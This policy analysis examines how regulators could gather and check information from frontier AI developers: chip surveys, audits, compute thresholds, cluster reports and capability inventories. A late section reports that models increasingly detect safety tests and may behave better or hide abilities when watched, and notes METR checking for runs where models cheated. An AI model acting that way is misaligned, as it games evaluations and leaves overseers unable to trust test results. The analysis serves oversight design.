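The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* covers 97 companies that put chips into products such as cars, aircraft and medical devices. Together they had almost $3 trillion in annual revenue. BIS asked them whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned foundries, which are factories that make chips for other companies:

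- 44% could not tell
- 38% said that some of their products did
- 17% could say that they sold products without any

These companies had little to gain from lying about this, and many had never received the information. They bought parts through distributors, or their suppliers treated the origin of a chip as a trade secret. Chips often have no visible mark showing who made them. For defence products that probably contained Chinese chips, companies could name the foundry in only 23% of cases, and larger fines would not have raised that figure.

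The results also varied with the definition of a Chinese chip. Products that contained or probably contained a chip from a Chinese-owned foundry made up 66% of sales. Including chips from foreign-owned factories in China, such as Samsung's, raised the share to 84%. BIS could report both numbers because its form distinguished the two kinds of factory. If it had asked only about "Chinese chips", each company would have chosen its own definition and nobody could have interpreted the total.

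BIS also asked companies how confident they were in what they knew about the chips in their products, and AI surveys should include a similar question. About a third had full or fairly high confidence, and 19% had no knowledge at all. The fully confident companies estimated that Chinese-owned foundries made 1.6% of their chips by value. Those with fairly high confidence said 0.7%, and the less confident ones said 1.1%. BIS found this consistency reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, since companies without good records may all have guessed a small number.

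A better check came from the 22 chip suppliers that BIS surveyed separately. A quarter of the chips sold by American companies came from firms that used Chinese-owned foundries, and those firms did 6% of their production there. This implies that about 1.5% of the chips came from Chinese-owned foundries, close to the 1.3% that the buyers estimated by value. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they come from different companies with different records. Three large companies also accounted for 80% of the Chinese chips that buyers identified, so auditors could have tested most of the estimate by visiting them.

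The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left out some of the uncertainty when it summarised the results for the public. *BIS Publishes Assessment on the Use of Mature-Node Chips* (2024) changed 44% to "about half" and 66% to "more than 2/3", and omitted the word "likely". In the same release Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, called companies "shockingly unaware" of where their chips came from. BIS obtained this useful finding only because companies could admit that they did not know. BIS had also promised that individual answers would not affect a company's chances of a government subsidy, which removed one reason to hide bad news.

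AI developers know their own models better than a carmaker knows its chips, but they may be just as ignorant about whether an expert could defeat their safeguards or what a more skilled tester could get a model to do. A survey of AI developers without a "don't know" option would hide these gaps in their knowledge.

### From documents to people inside the company

Suppose Fernhill reports that its new model gives novices very little help with biological weapons. Officials could check this in several ways, starting with the cheapest.

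They could ask for the test plan, the complete results and the minutes of the meeting that approved the model's release. If testers found a serious problem that the survey answer left out, these documents will probably show it, although Fernhill may have written its minutes with a regulator in mind. The European Commission can already demand such documents under Article 91. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already do.

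Officials could next require an outside audit. Auditors would repeat some of Fernhill's tests, interview its staff and check that the model it tested is the one it sells. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit and give very rough cost estimates.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | What auditors can find | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
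| 2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Careless practices; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that disables the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Even fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

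When they published this in January 2026, only level 1 was in use, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were among the few examples. They hoped level 2 would be ready by mid-year, but considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible for now. This is a serious limitation, because the first two levels, which are cheaper, are good at finding mistakes but poor at finding lies. A developer that wanted to hide a second training run could probably pass a level 1 audit.

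An audit also goes out of date. Fernhill might add a new tool to its model or relax a filter a week after the auditors leave. One remedy is to put evaluators inside the company permanently. They could follow decisions as Fernhill makes them, and might hear concerns that employees wouldn't write on a form. But they might also become less independent if they grow fond of their colleagues or hope for a job there.

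Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes making such evaluators compulsory. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and the company has already begun working with some voluntarily. The outline has five principles for a federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes the details, and three of the five concern information:

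- A company would assess the risks each time it started training a frontier model or began using one internally. It would disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.
- Every frontier developer would give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls.

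The other two principles would slow the industry's overall progress and limit the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases and training runs, which goes well beyond checking answers.

This is more demanding than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which asked developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Amodei favors compulsion because a single careless company could endanger the public even if all the others behaved well. He has a commercial interest, since Anthropic already bears some of these costs and its competitors may not. Still, it is notable that the head of a leading developer says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

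Government specialists could test Fernhill's model directly by trying to get dangerous help from it. They may know things about weapons that private auditors are not allowed to know. The result would not depend on Fernhill's honesty or skill, except that Fernhill would choose which version of the model to hand over. But the result could still be wrong if the test is poor, and it is "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what the testers intend, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

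Finally, officials could make it safe for employees to contradict their employer. Whistleblowers are probably the best protection against outright lies, because a secret training run would need engineers and at least one of them might object. California's SB 53 protects employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the most serious risks. An engineer who only keeps the cluster running would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Brundage and colleagues also propose rewards, at their highest level of audit, for reports of hidden computing or theft.

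Bommasani and colleagues also recommend safe harbours, meaning legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. Without this protection, a researcher who breaks a model's safeguards to test them may violate the developer's terms of use.

| Method | Most useful when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Document request | An answer is selective or ambiguous | Officials must know what to ask for |
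| Outside audit | The company is careless or has left things out | The cheaper levels rarely catch a deliberate lie |
| Embedded evaluators | Practices change between reports | Evaluators may become too close to the company |
| Government test | The company does not know what its model can do | The company chooses which model to supply |
| Whistleblowers | The company is lying | Someone must know the truth and be willing to report it |

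Officials do not need all five for every answer. If Fernhill's estimate of when training will end is off by a week, CAISI's testers can adjust their plans. Officials should spend the money where a wrong answer could be dangerous and the company has a reason to give one.

### Objections to relying on auditors

Companies usually pay their own auditors, as they will under the White House Accord. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as a warning, because its auditors approved its accounts before it collapsed in 2001. A common safeguard in financial auditing is to limit the share of income an auditor can earn from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. This is hard to apply to frontier AI, because an audit firm whose only clients were five frontier developers would earn an average of 20% of its income from each.

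Brundage and colleagues discuss other sources of payment, including insurers, a regulator-run fund and an industry levy, but say there is little evidence on which works best. A levy seems the most promising for a government that already runs a survey, because officials could choose the auditor and the company could not reward it for a favourable report. If 15 companies each needed a $1 million audit, the levy would have to raise $15 million, less than 1% of what the companies would spend if each did one $140 million training run.

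The shortage of skilled people is harder to solve with money. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, had 15 to 20. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, but CAISI would have to compete with auditors and developers for the same small group of people.

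The Carnegie report's staff list shows how small the field is. One of its writers now works for the California office that receives developers' reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. Long waiting periods between such jobs would protect auditors' independence but would also keep some of the best-qualified people out of auditing. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent company employees do narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit.

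Outside checks also put secrets at risk. An auditor may see more than BIS would have asked for, including the model weights, and a firm that audits several developers could carry one company's ideas to another. Companies can reduce the risk by making auditors work on the premises with monitored computers, and by dividing the most sensitive material among different people. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets evaluators run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

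Still, if the auditor sends the government only a conclusion, officials do not have to store a file worth stealing.

### Why auditors need something in writing

An auditor needs a definite claim to check, so audits can't replace surveys, though critics of surveys sometimes treat them as a substitute. Brundage and colleagues found that outsiders rarely verify particular claims by AI companies, partly because the claims are too vague. If Fernhill says it has "robust protections" for its weights, an auditor can only offer an opinion. If it says that 40 employees can reach the weights and that two people must approve every copy, an auditor can compare this with the access records and detect, for example, a 41st employee with access.

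Ziosi et al. write that one of the choices California has to make early is how much detail companies' published safety frameworks should contain. Officials designing a survey face the same choice. They could ask for numbers and dates, define terms such as "model" and "internal use", and require the company to name the record that supports each answer.

Officials could then use the survey answers to decide which companies to visit. They might audit every company that reports a dangerous capability or says it does not know who can access its model weights. They should also audit a few others at random, because a company that wants to avoid attention will give reassuring answers.

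## What compute thresholds and cluster operators' reports reveal

Officials can audit survey answers only from companies they surveyed. BIS chose the recipients of its January 2024 survey, and later proposed that every American company using more than a certain amount of computation should report. Officials often learn what a model can do only after the company has trained or even released it, as Belfield points out, but the company knows roughly how much computation it will use before it starts training.

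### How to estimate training compute

A developer can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters in the model by the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often whole words) it learns from, and then by six. For each token, the computer multiplies every parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which counts as two operations under BIS's counting rule. It then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

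A model with 500 billion parameters needs about 3 trillion operations per token. With 33 trillion tokens, the total is 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the American threshold of 10²⁶. With 34 trillion tokens, the total is 1.02 × 10²⁶, just above it. The developer could avoid reporting by leaving out the last trillion tokens, which would probably make little difference to the model.

The formula should count only the parameters used for each token, which in "mixture-of-experts" models are a fraction of the total. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An official who used the full 671 billion would get 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high. Officials should therefore ask developers for both the total and the per-token parameter counts.

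Officials can also estimate computation from the hardware. A cluster at BIS's proposed threshold, with about 100,000 chips, would reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days at 40% of its peak speed. A cluster half that size would take 58 days, and one with 20,000 chips would take 145 days. These are reasonable lengths for a training run, so many clusters below BIS's threshold could train a model using 10²⁶ operations. To get reports from every cluster that could do so within five months, BIS would have to lower the cluster threshold to about a fifth of the proposed level.

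In its Federal Register proposal, BIS also did not say whether operators should use their chips' speed with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Many AI chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit numbers, so a cluster of 60,000 chips could be above the threshold at 8-bit speed and below it at 16-bit speed. BIS could avoid the problem by asking for the number and type of chips and doing the calculation itself.

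### How many models are above each threshold

The research group Epoch AI identified 33 models that had probably used at least 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for extra duties. It thought another 22 were below the threshold but could not rule them out. The list ends in mid-2025, so it includes none of today's leading models.

Far fewer models had reached 10²⁶. The first was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, five months after BIS published its proposal. Epoch AI puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and, much more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶.

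The best guide to how many models now exceed 10²⁶ FLOP is a projection by Epoch AI, which expected about 30 such notable models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by GovAI, forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

| Threshold | What counts towards it | Models above it by mid-2025 | Forecast |
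|---|---|---|---|
| EU: 10²⁵ operations | All computation used to improve the model before release | 33, and possibly up to 22 more | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| BIS proposal: 10²⁶ | A training run; unclear whether to add later fine-tuning | Grok-3, perhaps Claude Opus 4 | About 30 by the start of 2027 |
| California: 10²⁶ | The original run and all later fine-tuning | At least the same models | Probably slightly more than for the BIS proposal |

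The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, an average of nearly three each. At that rate, 30 models above 10²⁶ would come from about 11 developers, which is within BIS's estimate of up to 15 companies.

Outsiders cannot count these models reliably because most leading developers no longer publish the necessary figures. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and none of the nine is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It bases many of the others on how the model's test scores compare with those of models whose training compute is known. When tested on known cases, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. With a typical error, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.9 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶, so only OpenAI can say whether GPT-4.5 was above the American threshold.

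Officials also have to decide whether to raise a threshold as training runs grow. Belfield says the 10²⁶ threshold is supposed to rise over time so that it still covers only a few systems. This keeps the work manageable, but larger models do not make earlier ones safer. If a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations could help someone build a biological weapon in 2025, it still can in 2027. A sensible compromise would be to keep a short registration form for every model above the old threshold and send the long questionnaire only to developers of models above the new one.

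### What the thresholds miss

Bommasani and colleagues listed Alibaba's QwQ-32B among the most capable models of March 2025. It has about 32 billion parameters, so Alibaba could have trained it on 50 trillion tokens and stayed below the EU's training-compute threshold. Developers can build strong models with modest compute in several ways.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. Suppose Fernhill, a fictional American developer, trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of which were generated by its 500-billion-parameter model. The training takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Generating the trillion tokens takes another 10²⁴, because a model uses only about two operations per parameter for each token. The EU counts both, but the total is only 2.8 × 10²⁴. It doesn't count the computation used to train the large model,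 although the small one may have acquired many of the large model's abilities. Officials could partly fix this by asking which other models generated the training data.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. BIS counted this as training but did not say how to add up the operations. Suppose Fernhill trains another 500-billion-parameter model on 24 trillion tokens of text, which takes 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The model then generates 8 trillion tokens of attempts, which takes 8 × 10²⁴ operations, and learns from all of them, which takes another 2.4 × 10²⁵. Fernhill's total is 9.6 × 10²⁵ without the operations used to generate the attempts and 1.04 × 10²⁶ with them, so it exceeds the threshold only if those operations count, which BIS did not specify.

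Developers can also make a trained model more capable by letting it work longer on each question. If Fernhill lets its model write 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000 before answering, each answer takes about a hundred times as much computation. The answers may be much better, but the training compute stays the same. This is also why Epoch AI did not estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores.

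Splitting a training run across several sites mainly affects cluster reports. Suppose Fernhill has 60,000 chips in each of two states, connected by a link slower than the 300 gigabits per second in BIS's definition. Neither site is large enough to require a report, although together they are well above the threshold. Fernhill would still have to report the training run, because the total number of operations is the same wherever the chips are. But BIS would have no cluster report to compare with Fernhill's account. Belfield acknowledges that advances in this kind of distributed training would weaken the case for regulating AI through computation.

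The American proposal left out most foreign developers. Five of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list are based outside the United States: ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu in China, Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia. Their models were all below the 10²⁶ threshold, so they would not have had to report anyway, but a foreign developer above it could also have avoided reporting if no American entity or staff were involved. The EU would include such a developer if it offered its model in Europe. A company that has no American entity or staff involved, does not offer its model in Europe and trains on its own chips at home would fall outside both the American and EU requirements.

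### Thresholds based on the company

Many of these gaps appear because officials apply the threshold to one model or one training run at a time. They could instead look at the whole company, for example its annual spending on AI research or the total computing power it uses. Fernhill could then no longer avoid reporting by distilling a model or stopping a run early. Officials would also learn about research projects and models that the company uses only internally, and would not have to decide whether two stages of training belong to the same run.

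The main objection is that a company's size is a poor guide to what it is building. A supermarket chain might spend heavily on AI to forecast demand, while a new laboratory with no revenue might be close to a dangerous breakthrough. Spending on AI research is therefore a better measure than revenue, although companies have some freedom to decide which costs count as research.

California's law uses both computation and revenue, but it considers revenue only for developers that exceed 10²⁶ operations. A company with high revenue and several powerful models just below that level therefore has no duties under the law. The law would cover more developers if meeting either condition were enough.

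The European Commission can apply the extra duties to a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations if it judges the model to be as capable or influential as models above that threshold. Among other factors, it can consider how many users the model has. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and want policymakers to be able to replace the measure as well as update the cutoff.

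A survey can use a broader threshold than a law that requires safety tests, because a company included by mistake only loses some time. BIS could ask every company that owns or rents more than, say, 10,000 advanced AI chips to state on a two-page form what it uses them for. BIS would then send the detailed questions only to companies developing advanced models.

### What cluster operators can see

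Operators generally know much more about their hardware and customers than about the customers' models. How much an operator knows also depends on what kind of business it runs. A colocation company rents space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own machines, so it may not even know which chips are in the building.

| | Colocation company | Cloud company | Developer with its own cluster |
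|---|---|---|---|
| Location and power use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number and type of chips | Often not | Yes | Yes |
| Who uses them | The tenant, but not the tenant's customers | The paying customer | Its own staff |
| How long a job runs | Can only guess from power use | Yes | Yes |
| The model, its purpose and its abilities | No | Usually not | Yes |

The operator with the most knowledge is the least useful as an independent check. A cloud company is more useful, although it may not be neutral either. Amazon and Google, for example, have both invested in Anthropic and rent computing power to it.

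Heim and colleagues suggest four roles for cloud companies in AI regulation: protecting the systems they host, keeping records for officials, verifying customers' claims and acting against customers who break the rules. Record-keeping is the easiest to combine with a survey, because cloud companies already keep billing records. Verification is harder, since a customer with trade secrets will not want the cloud company to look at its code.

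Belfield describes a method that would reveal less. An auditor sends a small mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips and measures how quickly they reply. A chip that doesn't reply in time may be busy with other work. This indicates whether a chip is in use, but not what it is doing. If a secret training run occupied 1% of a cluster, 300 random puzzles would have about a 95% chance of reaching at least one of its chips. Most chips in a commercial cluster are busy for ordinary reasons, so the method works best if the operator has said in advance which chips should be idle.

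### Identifying foreign customers

Three days after BIS sent out its AI survey in January 2024, the Commerce Department published a proposal that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers, much as banks must identify people who open accounts. The companies would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and contact information. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same.

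Under the proposal, cloud companies would also have to tell the Commerce Department if a foreign customer's job could train a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. Belfield writes that reports on data centres, training runs and large foreign cloud jobs are together meant to prevent anyone from carrying out a frontier training run undetected. The cloud reports could have covered some foreign developers that BIS's quarterly reports would leave out.

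The department never finished the rule. The duty to report on large AI models came from the Biden order that President Trump later revoked, but the part about identifying customers did not depend entirely on that order because it goes back to one Trump signed in January 2021.

Even a finished rule would have had gaps. The customer who pays is not always the one who uses the chips, and a foreign developer could rent them through an American subsidiary. It could also divide its work among several cloud companies. If it rented 10,000 chips from each of five companies for 90 days and ran them at 40% of peak speed, each company would supply about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the American threshold, but the total would be about 1.6 × 10²⁶. Training a single model this way is awkward, but a developer could easily use separate companies for experiments, reinforcement learning and writing artificial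 training data. An office could calculate the total only if all five companies reported to it, which would require a lower threshold for each.

### Checking a developer's account against its hardware

Suppose Fernhill rents from a cloud company, for 90 days, a whole cluster with a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second. Fernhill tells BIS that it carried out one training run of 10²⁶ operations in that time. The cloud company confirms the number of chips and the dates, and says the chips were in use throughout.

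At 40% of its peak, the cluster would have performed 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations over the 90 days. The reported run accounts for about a third of them, which leaves about 2.1 × 10²⁶ for Fernhill to explain. That would be enough for two more training runs above the threshold, but Fernhill could also have used all of it for ordinary work.

| Innocent use | How much it could explain | Records that could confirm it |
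|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' questions | All of it, if a 500-billion-parameter model processed 210 trillion tokens | Customer traffic and bills |
| Small experiments | 10²⁶ operations, for a hundred runs of 10²⁴ each | The schedule of jobs on the cluster |
| Reinforcement learning and artificial training data | 3.2 × 10²⁵, for the 8 trillion tokens in the earlier example | Job records and stored data |
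| Repeating a week of training after a fault | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Error logs and saved copies of the model |
| Lending 10,000 chips to another company | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | The contract and the other company's records |

Some of these explanations are easy to test. If Fernhill says that customers used all the remaining computation, and it charges an average of $5 per million tokens, those customers should have paid about $1 billion. If its revenue for those months was only $100 million, officials would want to know whether most of its users were on a free service. Fernhill's own staff might also be using the model heavily, which officials would want to know regardless of the revenue gap.

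The calculation has a serious weakness because the cloud company knows how long Fernhill had the chips but may not know how efficiently it used them. At 30% of peak speed the cluster would have performed 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations, and at 50% it would have performed 3.9 × 10²⁶. The difference of 1.6 × 10²⁶ could hide an entire unreported training run. Officials should therefore ask for rates of use measured on the chips. Without these measurements, the comparison can show that a developer's account is incomplete, but not that the developer lied.

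The check also depends on knowing about every cluster. If Fernhill had secretly rented a second one abroad, its account of the first could be accurate, and the check would not reveal the second.

### Do operators answer?

The EU's reporting rules for data centres are a discouraging precedent. According to the European Commission, the Energy Efficiency Directive requires every data centre with a power demand above 500 kilowatts to report on its energy performance. Operators report each centre's location, electricity use, water use and share of renewable energy, usually to a national authority that passes the data to the Commission.

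About 36% of data centres took part in the first round of EU reporting, in 2024. IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* puts the number at about 770, out of an estimated total of more than 2,000. The Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* reports that about one in six took part in Ireland, which has a large data-centre industry, and none in Czechia. The foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for an internet without fossil fuels, knew of no consequences for operators that did not report.

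Operators often regard these figures as trade secrets. To reassure them, the EU let operators keep the figures from the public as long as they sent them to the authorities, but most still did not report. Confidentiality concerns also compromised the second round of reporting, according to Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026).

The answers that did arrive were not always comparable. Uptime Institute (2025), which advises data-centre operators, found that the form mixed incompatible measures of computing capacity for ordinary servers and for servers with GPUs, the kind of chip most common in AI. As a result, nobody could use the database to work out how much AI computing power a site had. Uptime recommended letting operators say which measure they had used.

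Incomplete data can still be useful. The reports showed a gap of about 40% in a standard measure of energy efficiency between the groups of largest and smallest data centres. The Green Web Foundation had expected a larger gap, having heard large operators argue that Europe's many small data centres waste enormous amounts of energy. But inefficient sites may have been less willing to report, so the true gap could be larger.

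The United States has no comparable compulsory survey yet. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, began three voluntary trials in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. The agency identified 196 companies and asked each to report on at least one data centre (EIA, 2026). The agency's head told two senators that the EIA planned to make a later survey mandatory, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). The EIA does not appear to have published a response rate for the trials.

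On 27 November 2026 the EIA proposed an annual survey of every data centre designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey is expected to have 1,400 respondents and to cost them about $1.16 million a year in total, or 8.7 hours of work each. The EIA's notice doesn't specify whether they will have to answer. A recent survey in Texas suggests this matters. Martinez (2026) reported in *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* that when a state agency asked data-centre companies how much water they used, fewer than a third replied.

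The EIA's one-megawatt threshold is lower than it needs to be to cover frontier AI training. If each chip and its share of the server use 1.3 kilowatts, a one-megawatt site holds fewer than 800 chips and would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The survey should therefore include every site that could train a frontier model, along with more than a thousand that could not. The EIA also plans to count a campus of several buildings with shared power and cooling as one facility, so a developer could not split its cluster into separate facilities just by adding a building on the same campus.

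Electricity companies may be better sources than the operators. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a measure approved by federal energy regulators that requires utilities to list customers using 50 megawatts or more. Fifty megawatts can power roughly 30,000 to 40,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁶ operations in about three months. A utility measures its customers' electricity use itself and has little reason to protect one that hides a cluster from BIS. The lists would still miss a site that generates all its own electricity, which is one reason EIA asked about on-site generation in its trials.

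A survey of frontier developers need not have the low response rate seen in Europe, because officials can telephone 15 companies every week if necessary, while 2,000 data centres under 27 national governments are much harder to chase. BIS can also issue subpoenas and refer wilful refusals for prosecution. But making a survey compulsory achieves little if officials do not follow up with those who ignore it.

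### How to measure coverage

BIS could find out how many clusters its survey had missed by comparing the answers with a list from other sources. Utilities could name their largest customers, and chip makers could supply sales records. Belfield points out that many steps in producing advanced chips involve only one to three companies, so BIS would not have to ask many firms.

Suppose these records show 40 large clusters in the United States, and the survey produced reports on 30, including 24 of those 40. The survey then reached 60% of the clusters in the records. If it also reached 60% of all clusters, including those missing from the records, there would be 50 in total (30 divided by 0.6). Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The true number of clusters is probably higher, because an owner who hides a cluster from BIS may also hide it from the other sources,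 for example by buying chips through intermediaries and generating its own power.

BIS could then ask the operator of every cluster it had found to name its ten largest customers, and check whether each customer developing advanced models had received the survey. It could publish the share of these developers that had not, without naming any company. If the share were close to zero, the existing thresholds would be good enough for now. If several developers were missing, BIS could look at why each had been missed, and would then know whether to lower the threshold, count computation differently or base the duty to report on the company instead.

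## How well developers' answers track AI capabilities

Even if a survey covered every large cluster and training run, officials would still have to guess what the resulting models can do. They could ask each developer for a capability inventory, a structured list of its models, released or not, with what each can do and how the developer tested it. In 2024, BIS planned to ask for red-team results but did not describe anything this complete.

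### What an inventory should ask

Developers' answers matter most for unreleased models, because outsiders can test the released ones themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reports in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are emerging earlier than before, during development.

Charnock and colleagues wrote the most detailed questions so far about models that companies use internally. The table combines some of their questions with ideas from earlier proposals, such as asking for forecasts and the conditions of each test.

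| Subject | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Identity | Every model in training or in use by staff, its release status, and which other models generated its training data |
| Test scores | The score, the version of the test, the tools and computing budget allowed, and the number of attempts |
| Dangerous abilities | Results on weapons, hacking and self-copying, including the best result any tester obtained |
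| Internal use | The model's tasks, how many employees can use it, and whether it works alone for seconds, hours or days |
| AI-run research | How much research AI completes alone, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
| Forecasts | What the company expects its next model to be able to do, and when |

Officials would need a rule about which versions of a model developers should list. They could ask for one entry per family of similar models, plus a separate entry for any version that is clearly better at something dangerous.

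If a company could answer only a few questions, Charnock and colleagues would ask how its internal models differ from its public ones. Fernhill could answer in two sentences that its internal model writes about as well as its public one but finds software flaws that the public one misses. The researchers would also ask what share of a company's internal computing goes to unreleased models. If that share rises sharply, the company may be handing more of its research to AI. Competitors would like to know this too, so the researchers suggest giving the figure to regulators privately.

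Asking how much AI research AI does is harder. Suppose that in one month Fernhill's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) complete 80 tasks that would each take a person 15 minutes, while its researchers complete 20 tasks that take 20 hours each. AI has done 80% of the tasks but less than 5% of the work, measured in human time. Officials should therefore ask for the number of tasks in each length range and the agents' success rate in each.

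Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in October 2026 that companies be required to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The framework would give Washington "a closer look" at the practice, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). California already receives summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of AI, but a company could write one without saying how much of its research is done by AI.

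Charnock and colleagues want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a company significantly changes how it uses AI internally. They admit that "significant change" doesn't yet have a good definition. They discuss requiring an update whenever something invalidates the company's safety case, its written argument that the model is safe enough to use. They don't estimate the cost, but expect most of it to come from building the first inventory.

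They also think companies have little incentive to mislead, because officials can later compare the companies' published safety frameworks with events. This view is probably too optimistic about selective answers, one of the four kinds of error described earlier. A company can also give a complete and honest answer that misleads officials.

### Why honest answers can mislead

Tests become less informative as models improve. If three of the official answers on a 100-question test are wrong, a perfect model would score about 97, and a very good one might score 96. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking developers for scores on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, and RE-Bench, which tests AI research, but note that the best models may already be close to the top of both.

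METR has had the same problem with its time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It has since added harder tasks. Officials would also have to replace their tests regularly, which would make it harder to compare answers from one year to the next.

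Scores also depend on how much effort the testers allow. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in November 2026, but it averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, according to *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026). It generated almost four times as much text as the median competitor. With a budget of a dollar per task, it might well have scored lower.

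The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model has a 20% chance of writing a working cyberattack each time it tries, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Fernhill could truthfully report either number. An attacker who can easily tell whether an attack worked will keep trying, so officials should care more about the 89%.

Testers also choose the software that gives a model its tools. METR tries several set-ups on a small group of tasks, fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability, and then runs each of the remaining tasks six times. It also looks for runs in which the model cheated to get its score. A developer in a hurry to release a model may do less of this.

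Another difficulty is that models increasingly suspect when they are being tested. When AISI tested whether a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 behaved as intended, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in such a test, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

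A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users, or hide an ability. The 96% doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 did either. It may also suspect tests during ordinary work, which would reduce the effect of its suspicion on the comparison. But officials can't assume that good behaviour in the test will continue outside it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

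An inventory could ask three things about this:

- how often the model mentioned or considered that it might be in a test
- whether it behaved differently in the runs where it did
- how often it mentions tests during real work

Companies could answer all three questions from their records if the model writes down its reasoning. If a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write that down, the company and the officials might both miss it.

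Companies choose which measures to publish. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had achieved its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not include a minimum success rate.

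OpenAI also reported that its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. As Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out, this figure measures how long the agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds as much to it as one that spends eight hours making a discovery. The figure therefore doesn't show that AI made OpenAI's research about three times faster.

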